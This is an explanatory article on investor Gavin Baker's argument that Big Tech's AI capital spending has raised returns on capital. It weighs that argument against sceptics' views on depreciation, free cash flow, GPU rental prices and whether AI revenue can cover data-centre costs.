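# Gavin Baker on Big Tech's AI spending, returns on capital and the AI bubble debate

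## Who is Gavin Baker, and what is the dispute over AI spending about?

Gavin Baker is an American technology investor, the founder and chief investment officer of Atreides Management, and a prominent defender of large technology companies' spending on artificial intelligence. The dispute centers on Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon and Meta, which the industry calls hyperscalers because they run very large cloud data centers. Together, the four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 on buildings, chips, power equipment and other long-lived assets.

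Baker argues that this spending has raised the return the companies earn on their capital, and that it differs from the telecom buildout of the late 1990s, which left most of the new optical cable unused. Sceptics answer that AI brings in too little revenue to justify the spending, and that the companies overstate their profits by assuming their chips will stay useful for too many years.

### Career and financial interests

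Baker joined the fund manager Fidelity Investments in 1999, a year before technology shares crashed. In *Gavin Baker and David George on Positional Strategy in AI*, an October 2025 interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), he spoke of "the privilege and the misfortune" of investing in technology then, and said the episode was really a telecom bubble. He later ran Fidelity's telecommunications fund from 2007 to 2009, its wireless fund from 2007 to 2011, and the much larger OTC Portfolio from 2009 to 2017, according to SALT's conference biography *Gavin Baker*. Business Insider's *Fidelity's star tech fund manager has left the company* reported that the OTC Portfolio held $12.66 billion when he left and that Nvidia was among its successful bets. Baker founded Atreides in 2019.

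Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, has been part of Baker's work for longer than any of these funds. He has covered the company since the turn of the century, according to the introduction to Invest Like the Best's *AI, Semiconductors, and the Robotic Frontier*, a 2024 podcast interview. He is also an ally of its founder, Jensen Huang, who resigned as chief executive on November 12, 2026, during an investigation by the board. The next day, Baker and Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital asked the board to take its time choosing a successor and to leave open the possibility of Huang's return, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia board urged to consider ‘potential return of Jensen Huang’* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story.

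Atreides has a large financial stake in the outcome. Large American investment managers must file a quarterly list of their US-listed shares and options, known as a 13F, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Equibles' *Atreides Management, LP* republishes the firm's list for June, and Arkolith republishes the one for March. Together they show how the portfolio changed during 2026. The lists leave out private companies, which the firm also buys, according to Boston Investment Conference's *Gavin Baker*. The most recent list, in HoldingsIntel's *Atreides Management, LP*, shows holdings as of September 30.

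| Company | Business | Shares held, June 30, 2026 | Shares held, September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Rockets, satellites and, through xAI, AI models | $4.67 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Astera Labs | Chips that link the processors in AI servers | $588 million | $875 million |
| Meta | Social media and AI | $227 million | $633 million |
| Cerebras | AI chips that compete with Nvidia's | $687 million | $620 million |
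| Nvidia | AI chips | $250 million | $337 million |
| Micron | Memory chips | $821 million | $323 million |
| Nebius | Renting out AI chips | $18 million | $267 million |

SpaceX made up almost two fifths of the $10.7 billion in shares that Atreides reported for September. Over the summer, the firm more than halved its Micron holding and doubled its number of Astera Labs shares. In June it also held $212 million of CoreWeave, a "neocloud", or newer cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. This holding is relevant to Baker's interviews because he has used figures from CoreWeave and Nebius, another neocloud, to argue that AI data centers pay for themselves quickly.

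The same filings show that Atreides also held put options, which rise in value when the underlying shares fall, on funds that track the Nasdaq-100 index and the chip industry. These options covered about $5 billion of shares in September, up from $2.4 billion in June and $808 million in March. A 13F values an option by the shares it covers, so Atreides paid far less than $5 billion for them. Investors often buy such options to insure shares they own, and the position doesn't contradict Baker's optimism about AI. But it grew faster than the share portfolio while Baker was telling interviewers that demand was accelerating.

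All this is a reason to prefer the parts of Baker's case that anyone can check against company accounts over the parts that rest on private conversations in Silicon Valley, but it doesn't make his case wrong.

Most of Baker's case comes from podcasts. Baker appeared on *Invest Like the Best* in August 2024, December 2025, May 2026 and August 2026, and on *All-In*, a show hosted by technology investors, in June 2026. The firm a16z posted its first interview with Baker, *Is there an AI bubble?*, on October 30, 2025, and held a second in late August 2026. The latest statements are from November 17, 2026, when Baker spoke to CNBC and the technology show TBPN.

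### What the companies spend, and how they account for it

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last for years. The four companies' combined capex was roughly $150 billion in 2023, $250 billion in 2024 and $410 billion in 2025. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts the 2026 total at $720–740 billion, based on the forecasts the companies gave with their third-quarter results: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same total. In January, the forecasts totaled about $640 billion.

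The companies have not given spending figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald, a blogger, thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely, which would be a smaller percentage increase than the one in 2026. Some of the spending is already hard to cancel. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations.

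A company spreads the cost of capex over the asset's expected years of service, its useful life, instead of deducting it all from profit in the year it spends the money. The part deducted each year is called depreciation. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capex, the vast majority of it on technical infrastructure. About 65% of the infrastructure money went on servers and networking equipment, to which Alphabet generally gives a useful life of six years, and the rest on data centers, with lives of seven to 40 years. If infrastructure had taken the whole $51.4 billion, the servers and networking equipment would have cost about $33.4 billion. Spread equally over six years, that is $5.6 billion a year, or $1.4 billion a quarter. A useful life of three years would double the yearly charge, which is why so much of the sceptics' case depends on how long a chip lasts.

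Two measures of cash avoid this problem. Operating cash flow is the cash a business produces before capex, and free cash flow is what remains after it. Alphabet's operations brought in about $42.3 billion in that quarter, but it spent more than that on capex, so its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. A European fine and a build-up of chip inventory also reduced the figure. Amazon and Meta had negative free cash flow in the same quarter. Over twelve months, the four companies' combined free cash flow was still positive at $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. Baker had seen the direction early. In the October 2025 interview, he began a sentence about free cash flow at some of the companies and trailed off with "well, you know".

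A company can therefore report healthy profits while its free cash flow disappears, so both sides can use accurate figures. Baker prefers to cite returns and operating cash flow, while critics prefer to cite free cash flow and depreciation.

How the chips are used also matters. Most AI models run on graphics processing units, or GPUs, the kind of chip that Nvidia sells. Training means making a model by having the chips process enormous amounts of data, often for months, before the developer has anything to sell. Inference means running the finished model each time someone asks it a question or gives it a task, which is what customers pay for. A data center full of GPUs doing training is in use, but the revenue that justifies it comes later.

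### Three things "bubble" can mean

People who call the AI buildout a bubble may mean that share prices are too high, that companies are building more capacity than customers will pay for, or that someone is borrowing money they won't be able to repay. Baker has answered all three claims, at different times and with different evidence.

Baker compares Nvidia's share price with that of Cisco, which sold networking equipment during the 1990s boom. He told a16z in October 2025 that Cisco's shares peaked at 150 or 180 times its yearly earnings, while Nvidia's stood at about 40 times. This comparison assumes Nvidia's earnings will hold up, but a good part of them comes from the AI spending in dispute. If customers cut their orders and Nvidia's profit halved, the same share price would be 80 times earnings.

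Baker considers overbuilding the serious charge against AI spending. 金融界's *AI投资还在继续增长！顶尖科技投资人最新对话* (2026), a Chinese translation of the November 17 interviews, reports that Baker described a real bubble as capacity built far beyond actual demand, and did not think the industry had reached that point. Baker cited a rise in GPU rental prices in October, based on figures from the data firm Silicon Data and a competitor. Baker also welcomed the shortages of electricity and chips, because they slow construction and give demand time to catch up, and expected spending to grow in 2027 and perhaps in 2028. *知名科技投资人Gavin Baker*, by 龙 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that Baker had gone further in late August, telling a16z that building too little was the greater worry. Rising rental prices are good evidence against a glut today, but weaker evidence about data centers that will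 open in 2028.

Baker has conceded most on debt. AI shares fell by 40% to 60% in July 2026, and in an interview soon afterwards he dismissed most of the explanations but took the credit market seriously. Real interest rates had risen, lenders were demanding a larger interest premium from corporate borrowers, and a Meta bond had sold on much worse terms than expected, according to 龙 in *知名科技投资人Gavin Baker谈AI暴跌*. Baker replied that the companies might not need to borrow so much. Operating cash flow at Microsoft, Meta and Amazon was growing by 32%, up from 28% a quarter before, and if that growth kept accelerating, they could pay for more of the construction themselves. But by the end of September, capex had risen by more than operating cash flow, so free cash flow had fallen.

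A buildout can go wrong in one of these ways without going wrong in the others. By Baker's account, share prices collapsed in July 2026 while GPU rents were rising. A hyperscaler that paid for everything in cash could end up with half-empty data centers and write off billions, but have no debt to repay. A neocloud could rent out every GPU and still go bankrupt if its loans came due before the rent had covered them and no lender would renew them.

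They can also trigger one another. Neoclouds and AI developers that rely on outside investors have more trouble raising money when share prices fall or lenders grow nervous. Some of these companies are the customers for the new capacity, so data centers that looked fully booked may turn out to have tenants who cannot pay.

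## Have the biggest spenders earned higher returns since the AI buildout began?

The biggest spenders have earned higher returns only in some cases, depending on the company and the period. Alphabet's return on capital rose between 2022 and 2024, which fits Baker's claim, but fell in 2025. From 2021 to 2025, returns fell at Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, but not at Amazon. Even where returns rose, some of the extra profit would have come without AI, and company accounts don't separate it from the profit due to AI.

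### Baker's claim

Return on invested capital, or ROIC, compares a company's profit with the money tied up in the business:

ROIC = yearly operating profit after tax ÷ invested capital

Invested capital is the money shareholders and lenders have put into a company, including past profits it has kept. A company that earns $20 billion after tax on $100 billion of capital has an ROIC of 20%. Shipp and Beale (2026) explain in *What Does Hyperscaler Capex Have to Earn?* that the usual test of an investment is whether it earns more than the company's cost of capital, the average return its lenders and shareholders require. An investment that earns less destroys value.

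Baker made the claim on *Invest Like the Best* in August 2024, in a segment that lasted about a minute, according to the show's timestamps. Deciphr AI's machine-made notes quote him as saying, "There has been a massive ROI on AI" (return on investment). He added that ROIC had gone up at all of the big technology companies since they raised their capex. It was early to judge, because the surge in spending was about a year old and many of the data centers it paid for had yet to open.

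Baker quantified the claim in October 2025, when he told a16z that the biggest buyers of GPUs had seen "around a 10 point increase". That would raise a company's return from 20% to 30%, for example. He didn't name the companies or the starting year.

By December, Baker found it strange that anyone still argued about these returns. He said the companies publish "audited quarterly financials" that anyone can use to calculate ROIC, according to Versolexis's unofficial transcript. Deep News' *Tech Investment Guru Gavin Baker* (2025) dates the interview to December 9. The accounts are less decisive than Baker made them sound. Auditors audit American companies' annual accounts but only review the quarterly ones. More importantly, ROIC isn't a standard line in the accounts, so each analyst has to decide whether to count spare cash, leases and half-built data centers as capital.

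### Where the gains came from

Baker's main explanation is advertising. Large internet companies have moved their recommendation systems, which choose the next video, post or ad each user sees, from ordinary processors (CPUs) to GPUs. A GPU does many calculations at once, so it can run a larger model in the fraction of a second before the page loads, and a better choice of ad brings in more money from the same audience. Baker credited the move with "massive efficiency gains" and faster revenue growth. He said the people responsible for revenue at these companies resent every GPU that goes to researchers, because they know how much they could sell with it.

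He also accepted that part of the rise came from lower operating costs. In the 2024 interview he had described companies trading human labor for GPU hours.

Baker counts better ads and a smaller payroll as returns on AI spending. Many people would object that these aren't what the AI boom is supposed to be about, but Baker's answer was "so what?" Lower costs are part of what a company expects from AI, and a dollar from a better-placed ad is worth as much as a dollar from a chatbot subscription. He is right, and critics who count only chatbot revenue understate the return.

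But a good return on one use of GPUs is weak evidence that the next use will pay off. Companies gain from switching from CPUs to GPUs only once, even if they can keep enlarging their recommendation models afterwards. Much of the newer spending goes into training general-purpose models and building data centers for cloud customers. Baker made a similar distinction in June 2026, when he told TBPN that Meta could clearly use GPUs to improve its ads, but that the market had "immense skepticism" about its ability to earn money from its assets as a whole. He inferred this from Meta's low market value relative to the book value of its buildings and equipment, and he thought the skepticism was warranted, according to CEOInterviews.AI's transcript.

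### What the company figures show

The figures least favorable to Baker come from New Constructs, an investment research firm. In *The Worst Is Yet to Come for AI Winners and Losers* (2026), the firm reports that ROIC fell between 2021 and 2025 from 53% to 40% at Alphabet, from 44% to 28% at Microsoft and from 40% to 28% at Meta. Amazon was the only one of the four hyperscalers where it didn't fall.

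The firm splits ROIC into two parts to explain the drop:

ROIC = (profit ÷ revenue) × (revenue ÷ invested capital)

The first part, the profit margin, held up or improved. The second, sales per dollar of capital, fell a long way because capital grew faster than sales. Suppose a company keeps 25 cents of each dollar of sales as profit and sells $1.60 a year for each dollar of capital. Its ROIC is 40%. If its margin rises to 28 cents but its sales drop to $1 for each dollar of capital, its ROIC falls to 28%, even though its managers can truthfully report record margins.

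Measuring from 2021 favors the sceptics because it was a boom year for online advertising. Alphabet's operating profit jumped that year without a matching rise in capital, as beelicapital points out in *Big Tech Incremental ROIC Analysis*. Profits were weak in 2022, so starting there favors Baker. Meta is the clearest case. Its accounts show that operating profit fell from $46.8 billion in 2021 to $28.9 billion in 2022, then returned to $46.8 billion in 2023, a recovery that counts as a gain when measured from 2022.

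The data service Stock Alarm lists Alphabet's return on invested capital (ROIC) for every year, so changes can be measured from several starting points. ROIC was 25.8% in 2024 and 21.8% in 2025.

| Starting year | Alphabet's ROIC that year | Change by 2024 | Change by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 12.8% | +13.0 points | +9.0 points |
| 2021 | 22.2% | +3.6 points | −0.4 points |
| 2022 | 21.1% | +4.7 points | +0.7 points |
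| 2023 | 22.4% | +3.4 points | −0.6 points |

Alphabet's ROIC gain is about ten points only if measured from before the pandemic boom. Most of that gain came in 2021, when ROIC rose from 13.1% to 22.2%, before ChatGPT existed and at least two years before capex surged. Measured from any later starting point, the gain was under five points at its peak and had roughly vanished by 2025.

Meta's returns look worse over the long run. It earned a pre-tax return of 92% on its capital in 2019 and has earned much less since, according to beelicapital, a blogger who owns the shares and is optimistic about them. Its capital doubled between 2023 and 2025.

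New Constructs puts Alphabet's 2025 ROIC at 40%, the data service OpenCapital at 27.5%, and Stock Alarm at 21.8%. They evidently define profit and capital differently, so it is only safe to compare each source's figures with its own figures for other years. Between 2021 and 2025, Alphabet's ROIC fell 13 points according to New Constructs but barely changed according to Stock Alarm.

Baker's ten-point increase could still be correct as an average across several companies from 2022 to early or mid-2025, with Meta's recovery accounting for much of it. That would be a real increase, but a different starting year would shrink it or turn it into a decrease.

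### How much of the extra profit came from AI?

Even if ROIC had risen from every possible starting year, that wouldn't show what AI had earned. A company with a profit of 80 on capital of 400, for example, has an ROIC of 20%. If it spends 100 on AI and its profit rises to 125 on capital of 500, its ROIC rises to 25%, and the AI spending seems to have paid off very well.

Now suppose that 40 of the extra 45 would have come anyway, because the economy grew and more people shopped online. The AI spending of 100 then brought in 5, a return of 5%. Without that spending, the company would have earned 120 on capital of 400, or 30%, so its ROIC rose by less than it otherwise would have.

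The same accounts fit many different stories, depending on how much of the 45 came from AI:

| Extra profit due to AI | Return on the AI spending | ROIC without the AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 30% |
| 15 | 15% | 27.5% |
| 25 | 25% | 25% |
| 45 | 45% | 20% |

In every row, the company reports a rise in ROIC from 20% to 25%. AI contributed to the rise only if it brought in more than 25 of the extra 45.

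In the second row, which bears on the sceptics' argument, the AI spending earns 15% and leaves ROIC lower than it would have been. If the company's cost of capital is 10%, shareholders are still better off. A company that used to earn 40% can make many good investments that lower its average return, so neither a fall nor a rise in ROIC proves whether the spending was wise.

Some analysts estimate the return on new spending by dividing the extra profit by the extra capital, a measure called incremental ROIC. The blogger Beelicapital allows a year for new equipment to start earning. Meta added $25 billion of capital in 2024 and earned $14 billion more before tax in 2025, an incremental return of 56%. For Alphabet, the blogger's figure dropped from 75% in 2024 to 22.8% in 2025. Wells Fargo concluded that the return on the four hyperscalers' new capital had gone from exceptional to roughly that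 of the average S&P 500 company, according to iTiger's *4 charts show why massive AI spending has started to weigh*, a repost from early 2026.

Incremental ROIC excludes the old capital but still treats all the growth in profit as a return on the new capital. Meta's operating profit in 2024 was about $69 billion. Suppose the existing business would have grown by a modest 10% with no new investment. That growth would account for about $7 billion of the $14 billion increase, and the return on the new capital would drop from 56% to 28%, which is still excellent.

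The error can also run the other way. Baker thinks the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by spending, no matter what its rivals do, even though all of them would be better off if they all spent less. He said in December 2025 that they are terrified they will be "gone forever" if they slow down and their competitors don't. If he's right, profit in the example might have dropped from 80 to 60 without AI spending, as customers left. The AI spending would then have earned 65 on 100.

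That is a good reason for any one company to keep spending. It is less reassuring for someone who owns shares in all four, since much of what each company gains by spending is profit it would otherwise have lost to the others. Baker's ROIC and prisoner's dilemma arguments are therefore in tension, because the more the companies spend out of fear, the less reason there is to expect their combined returns to rise.

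### Why profits arrive late

A company pays for a data center long before earning anything from it, because it first has to buy land and chips, put up the building, connect the power and get the machines working. Beelicapital puts Meta's usual delay at about a year. Meta had $61 billion of unfinished construction on its books, almost 90% of its 2025 capex.

This delay lowers ROIC because unfinished construction counts as invested capital in most calculations but brings in no profit. If the company in the example had spent its 100 but not yet opened the data center, its ROIC would have been 80 on 500, or 16%, however good the investment later turned out to be. Alphabet's incremental ROIC dropped partly because its data centers now take longer to build.

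Depreciation works in the companies' favor for a while. The yearly charge starts only when equipment enters service, so a company can spend enormous sums before its profit shows any of the cost. Epoch AI, a research institute, notes that the big spenders have continued to grow more profitable. Once the equipment is in service, the full charge begins, whether or not customers have arrived. Each year of depreciation then lowers the equipment's book value, and with it the capital used to calculate ROIC. If a company stopped building, its ROIC would rise for a few years simply because its servers were getting older.

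Shipp and Beale, who work for the brokerage LPL, estimated how this will affect returns in the cloud business. They combined Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud into one hypothetical average company, and calculated ROIC as its after-tax operating profit divided by the value of its buildings, equipment and leases. Several of the inputs are estimates, because Microsoft and Alphabet don't publish separate accounts for everything their cloud businesses own. ROIC was 16.7% in 2025. Using other analysts' average forecasts as of July 2026, they projected that it would fall to 13.9% in 2027 and recover to 17.1% by 2030. Depreciation would rise from 16.8% of revenue in 2025 to 31.6% in 2030, and revenue would have to grow by about 34% a year to absorb it.

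So even analysts who expect the spending to pay off expect returns to fall first. Baker's 2024 and 2025 statements cover a period when the old businesses produced most of the profit and most of the depreciation from the new spending was still to come.

### Baker's fear of an "air gap"

Baker himself worried about timing because Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed Hopper, was unusually hard to install. A full rack weighs about 3,000 pounds instead of 1,000, draws about 130 kilowatts instead of 30, and needs liquid cooling instead of air cooling. Blackwell chips had gone into service in large numbers only in the three or four months before the December 2025 interview. Baker said it takes another six to nine months to get them working as well as Hopper chips, whose quirks engineers already know.

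He also expected AI developers to use the new chips for training first and move them to inference later. "There's no ROI on training," he said. He had feared an "air gap" of perhaps three quarters in which capex was "unimaginably high", Blackwell chips were used only for training, and revenue stayed flat. ROIC would fall because capital would rise without an increase in profit.

Meta had already reported a quarter in which ROIC declined, Baker said, "and that was not good for the stock". In October he had told a16z that it was open to debate whether the spending on Blackwell would pay off, though he thought it would, and that returns might slip in 2026: "we should see that next year creep down a little bit." These remarks, which rarely appear alongside the ten-point claim, show that his position is more careful than the claim alone suggests.

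By December, Baker was less worried. For the first time, he said, large companies outside the technology industry had reported specific gains from AI. His example was C.H. Robinson, which matches freight with trucks. The company used to take 15 to 45 minutes to quote a price and answered only 60% of requests. With AI it was answering all of them in seconds, and its shares rose by about 20% after it reported results. This is good evidence that AI is useful to a freight broker, but it is indirect evidence about Microsoft or Alphabet, which benefit only as far as customers like C.H. Robinson pay more for computing.

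The air gap in revenue did not come in 2026. In May, Baker said that the AI developer Anthropic had added $11 billion of annualized revenue in one month, more than three well-known software companies had built up in a decade each. Anthropic's annualized revenue, which is its current pace of sales extended over a full year, was about $50 billion, and Baker thought it could have been $100 billion to $200 billion with enough chips, according to The Transcript Desk's *Gavin Baker on Orbital Compute, TSMC, and Frontier Models*. The hyperscalers' sales also grew. Meta's revenue rose 33% in the first quarter, and its operating profit was $5.3 billion higher than a year earlier. Amazon's cloud division had an operating margin of 37.7%. Google Cloud's was 32%, up from low single digits a few years before, though that excludes AI research costs that Alphabet reports elsewhere.

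Some investors thought this settled the debate. In August, the newsletter UncoverAlpha (2026) declared the idea of poor returns on AI capex "DEAD" in *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta Q2 earnings*, arguing that all four companies' results had directly answered the worry for the first time.

Alphabet's ROIC fell even as its profits grew. OpenCapital puts it at 25.9% in the first quarter of 2026, down from 31.3% a year earlier. Baker forecast a decline in October, but this drop of more than five points is larger than the "little bit" he expected, and it reverses about half of a ten-point gain.

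Training also still takes a large share of the money. On the investment podcast *BG2* in June 2026, where Baker was a guest, Clark Tang of Altimeter Capital suggested that about 35% of spending was not yet producing revenue because it went into developing the next model, according to The Transcript Desk's *The SpaceX IPO, Fable 5, AI Capex Update & Market Check*. Baker had described the gap as a few bad quarters between one generation of chips and the revenue from it. If developers start training a new model as soon as they finish the last one, roughly a third of the spending will not yet be earning a return at any given time, and that amount will grow as total spending grows.

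## Will the newer and larger investments earn their cost back?

The newer data centers will probably earn back their cost if customers keep paying mid-2026 prices. If prices fall by half, many will earn very little or lose money, even if their chips last a long time. Baker expects prices to hold because demand keeps growing faster than supply. The best-known sceptics made their case in 2024 and 2025, when AI revenue was much smaller, and some of their arguments are stronger today than others.

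### The sceptics' arithmetic

In *AI's $600B Question* (June 2024), David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, estimated how much AI would have to earn. He started with Nvidia's expected sales of about $150 billion a year and doubled that because chips make up only half the cost of a data center, with the rest going on buildings, energy and backup generators. He doubled it again so that the companies using the chips could keep half their revenue after the direct cost of providing the service (a 50% gross margin), which brought the total to $600 billion. Even with generous guesses about what AI already earned, that left a gap of about $500 billion.

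The $600 billion is what one year's chip purchases must bring in over the chips' lifetime. Spread over six years, that is $100 billion a year, a level OpenAI and Anthropic have together roughly reached. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in May 2026. OpenAI's was also about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune cited in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026).

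But spending has grown too. The four hyperscalers' capex from 2024 to 2026 comes to about $1.4 trillion. With Cahn's second doubling, those data centers would have to generate $2.8 trillion in revenue over their lives, or more than $460 billion a year for six years. This test is too harsh, because some of the capex has nothing to do with AI, and the companies also earn money from better ads and from many other cloud customers. Still, the gap Cahn described has widened in dollars, even though revenue has grown.

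Jim Covello, Goldman Sachs's head of stock research, was more worried about whether AI was useful enough for its price. In the bank's report *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?* (June 2024), he asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve, since companies were about to spend roughly that much on it. He argued that the internet had replaced expensive ways of doing things with cheap ones from the start, while AI was an expensive replacement for cheap labor. His team had found that AI could update the team's company models faster than people could, but at six times the cost.

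Covello also thought the industry was complacent in assuming that costs would fall, but he was wrong. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Value Capture*, the cost of producing a token, the word fragment in which AI companies measure output, has plummeted because each new generation of chips produces far more tokens per dollar. Gross margins on inference rose from under 40% to over 70% within months, even as prices per token fell.

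Customers' spending also suggests that many find AI worth the price. According to 龙, Baker said in late August 2026 that companies built around AI were spending more than 10% as much on tokens as on staff, and that the better traditional companies had reached 1%. But the revenue still comes from few people. David George, the a16z partner who interviewed Baker, put AI companies' revenue at about $80 billion and guessed that fewer than 30 million heavy users were behind it. Baker thought there might be fewer than 10 million, which would mean an average of at least $8,000 a year from each. The industry therefore depends heavily on its current users, though it has plenty of room to find new ones.

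Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, argued in a November 2025 post on X that hyperscalers were assuming overly long lives for equipment with a product cycle of two to three years. He estimated that this would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and inflate 2028 profits by about 27% at Oracle and 21% at Meta. But chips can keep earning money after Nvidia releases new ones, so the accuracy of his estimate depends on how long customers will pay to use the old ones.

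Baker replied to this kind of argument in May 2026 without naming Burry. He said "AI skeptics" believe a GPU lasts "only a year or two", which is a shorter period than the cycle Burry cited and an easier claim to refute.

He did face an updated version of Cahn's question in June, when Brad Gerstner asked on *BG2* whether the industry could spend $1.5 trillion in 2027 for $300 billion of inference revenue. His colleague Andrew Fox guessed that AI developers' gross margins were 60% or 70%, and thought the math was starting to make sense, according to The Transcript Desk, whose unofficial transcript sometimes confuses the speakers. But high margins alone don't pay for data centers. If the developers keep 70% of $300 billion, only $90 billion goes on serving customers, including renting the chips. Much of the other $210 billion may go on renting chips for training, but only as long as the developers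 believe the next model will be worth the cost.

Baker thought $300 billion was too low. In May he had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach "well over $200 billion" in annualized revenue during 2026, The Transcript Desk reports, partly because they were replacing flat monthly fees with charges for each token. He had covered telecom companies as an analyst and remembered that mobile phone revenue growth slowed once everyone had unlimited plans. With OpenAI at about $50 billion, Anthropic would need more than $150 billion for the prediction to come true.

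### Spending out of fear

Baker thinks the fear behind the prisoner's dilemma described earlier influences the companies' budgets more than calculations like these do. He told a16z in October 2025 that Google co-founder Larry Page had apparently said he would rather go bankrupt than lose the race.

This can be rational up to a point. Suppose a company's existing business is worth $2 trillion, and it expects to lose $50 billion on an AI project. The project is still worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing the whole business by more than 2.5 percentage points. If the expected loss grows to $500 billion, the project has to lower that chance by more than 25 points, which is much harder to believe. Fear can therefore justify modest unprofitable spending, but large enough investments have to be justified by their expected returns.

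Baker's example of a company that slowed down too early is Microsoft. At Davos in January 2025, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, stood by a plan to spend $80 billion, but the company then eased off. Baker said in August 2026 that Microsoft regretted this and that OpenAI's aggressive buying had paid off. Microsoft has since returned to buying on a huge scale. In *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) write of a 10-gigawatt "awakening" and expect Microsoft to become the biggest customer for SpaceX's new data centers.

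Microsoft clearly underestimated demand, as Baker says. It may have missed some sales, and it may now have to pay a competitor's markup, but the slowdown wasn't fatal, and Microsoft remains one of the four biggest spenders. If a company can pause for a year and then catch up, its leaders have less reason to accept poor returns than the prisoner's dilemma implies.

### What a $50 billion data center has to earn

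The industry measures data centers by the electricity they can draw. Defenders of the spending often cite a one-gigawatt data center that costs $50 billion and brings in $25 billion a year. *Yield-on-cost vs. payback* traces these figures to David Sacks, a technology investor and White House adviser, who in October 2025 put the annual revenue at $25–30 billion. Baker used the same cost per gigawatt in August 2026.

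Calculating a return from the example requires further assumptions, which are not Baker's. Suppose chips account for $35 billion of the cost and buildings for $15 billion, the owner writes off the buildings over 15 years, and electricity, staff and other running costs come to $5 billion a year. If the chips last six years, annual depreciation is $5.8 billion for the chips and $1 billion for the buildings. That leaves an annual pre-tax profit of about $13.2 billion, or 26% of the original cost.

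| Life of the chips | Yearly return with revenue of $25 billion | Yearly return with revenue of $12.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 15% | −10% |
| 6 years | 26% | 1% |
| 10 years | 31% | 6% |
| 15 years | 33% | 8% |

Halving the chips' life from six years to three lowers the return by about 12 points, but halving the revenue lowers it by 25. Extending the life far beyond six years helps little, because a six-year life already removes most of the chips' yearly cost. The return therefore depends more on the price customers pay for computing than on how fast the chips depreciate.

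The lower revenue figure is plausible. Nebius, the neocloud, signed large deals in the second quarter of 2026 worth $20–25 million a year per megawatt, or $20–25 billion per gigawatt. But the base across its 2026 capacity was only about $12 million per megawatt, according to The Energy Mag's *Nebius Group Reports 454% Revenue Growth in Q2 2026*. MBI Deep Dives (2026) estimates in *The AI Compute Squeeze* that Meta's five-year, $12 billion contract with Nebius probably works out at $10–13 million a year per megawatt. The table's two columns therefore roughly match what a neocloud charges under new contracts and under older or longer ones.

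Revenue could also be higher. Clark Tang of Altimeter said on *BG2* that revenue at the best data centers had risen from $20 billion per gigawatt at the start of 2026 to $30 billion, and that some were approaching $40 billion. With six-year chips and the same costs, $40 billion would mean a return of 56%.

### Old chips and rising rents

Baker predicted in May 2026 that GPUs would last 10 to 15 years, whereas private lenders had been assuming three or four. His reason was a change in how data centers run AI models. A model first reads the user's prompt (prefill) and then writes its answer one token at a time (decode). During decode, the chip must fetch a large amount of data from memory for every token, so slow memory slows it down. Prefill processes many tokens at once and depends much less on memory speed.

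Data centers used to process prompts and write answers on the same chips. They can now use newer, specialized systems to write the answers and leave the prompts to Hopper chips, or even to Ampere, the previous generation. Baker thinks owners can use old GPUs this way until the chips physically fail. One of the newer systems he mentioned comes from Cerebras, in which Atreides has a large holding.

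A working chip isn't always worth keeping, though, because it takes up power and space that a newer chip could use to produce many more tokens. On *BG2*, Baker argued that when electricity is scarce, companies should choose Nvidia's chips over rivals' because more tokens per watt mean more revenue. The same reasoning counts against running a ten-year-old GPU.

Some evidence suggests that chips can have long useful lives. CoreWeave said in August that it had signed a contract running into 2029 for A100s, an Ampere chip that came out in 2020, at "an attractive price". MBI Deep Dives doubted that investors could infer much from the contract. Chips may wear out at different rates depending on how hard their owner runs them, how scarce power is, and whether the owner has less demanding work for old chips.

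Rents for newer chips have risen steeply. On *Invest Like the Best* in August, Baker described a start-up that had rented Blackwell chips seven months earlier for about $2 an hour each and expected to pay nearly $4 to renew. 龙 calls this a rise of 50–60%, but $2 to $4 is a rise of 100%. *There Is No Single 'AI Trade' and Demand Is Only Growing* (Byrne, 2026) also gives "roughly $2" and "about $4" from the same interview. Rounding could explain the conflict, since a rise from $2.40 to $3.70 would be 54%. By either figure, the rent rose by at least half when even optimists had expected it to fall.

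By October 20, the spot price of renting a B200, a Blackwell chip, had reached $8.77 an hour, according to Tunguz, in *How Large is the AI Circle?* The spot price is what customers pay to rent chips at short notice without a long contract. Few owners earn that much on average. SpaceX had negotiated about $5.27 per chip-hour and took in $2.44, less than a third of the spot price. Byrne points out that cloud companies sign long-term contracts, give discounts, own older chips and use some chips themselves, so their revenue doesn't double when the spot price does.

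Baker expects revenue to catch up as old contracts expire. He said in August that analysts' forecasts assume the hyperscalers' new Blackwell and Rubin chips will earn about as much per gigawatt as Ampere did. On that basis, the companies' operating cash flow would be $1.3–1.4 trillion. If the new chips earned somewhat less than Blackwells do today, operating cash flow would be about $2 trillion.

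That may well be a better forecast than the analysts', but it assumes that rents stay high after much more capacity opens. Jim Chanos, an investor who specializes in betting against companies, objects that developers are using spot prices to justify data centers that will last for decades, according to Pod Street Week (2026). The price data is also limited. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* warns lenders that there are very few well-constructed indices of GPU rents besides its own.

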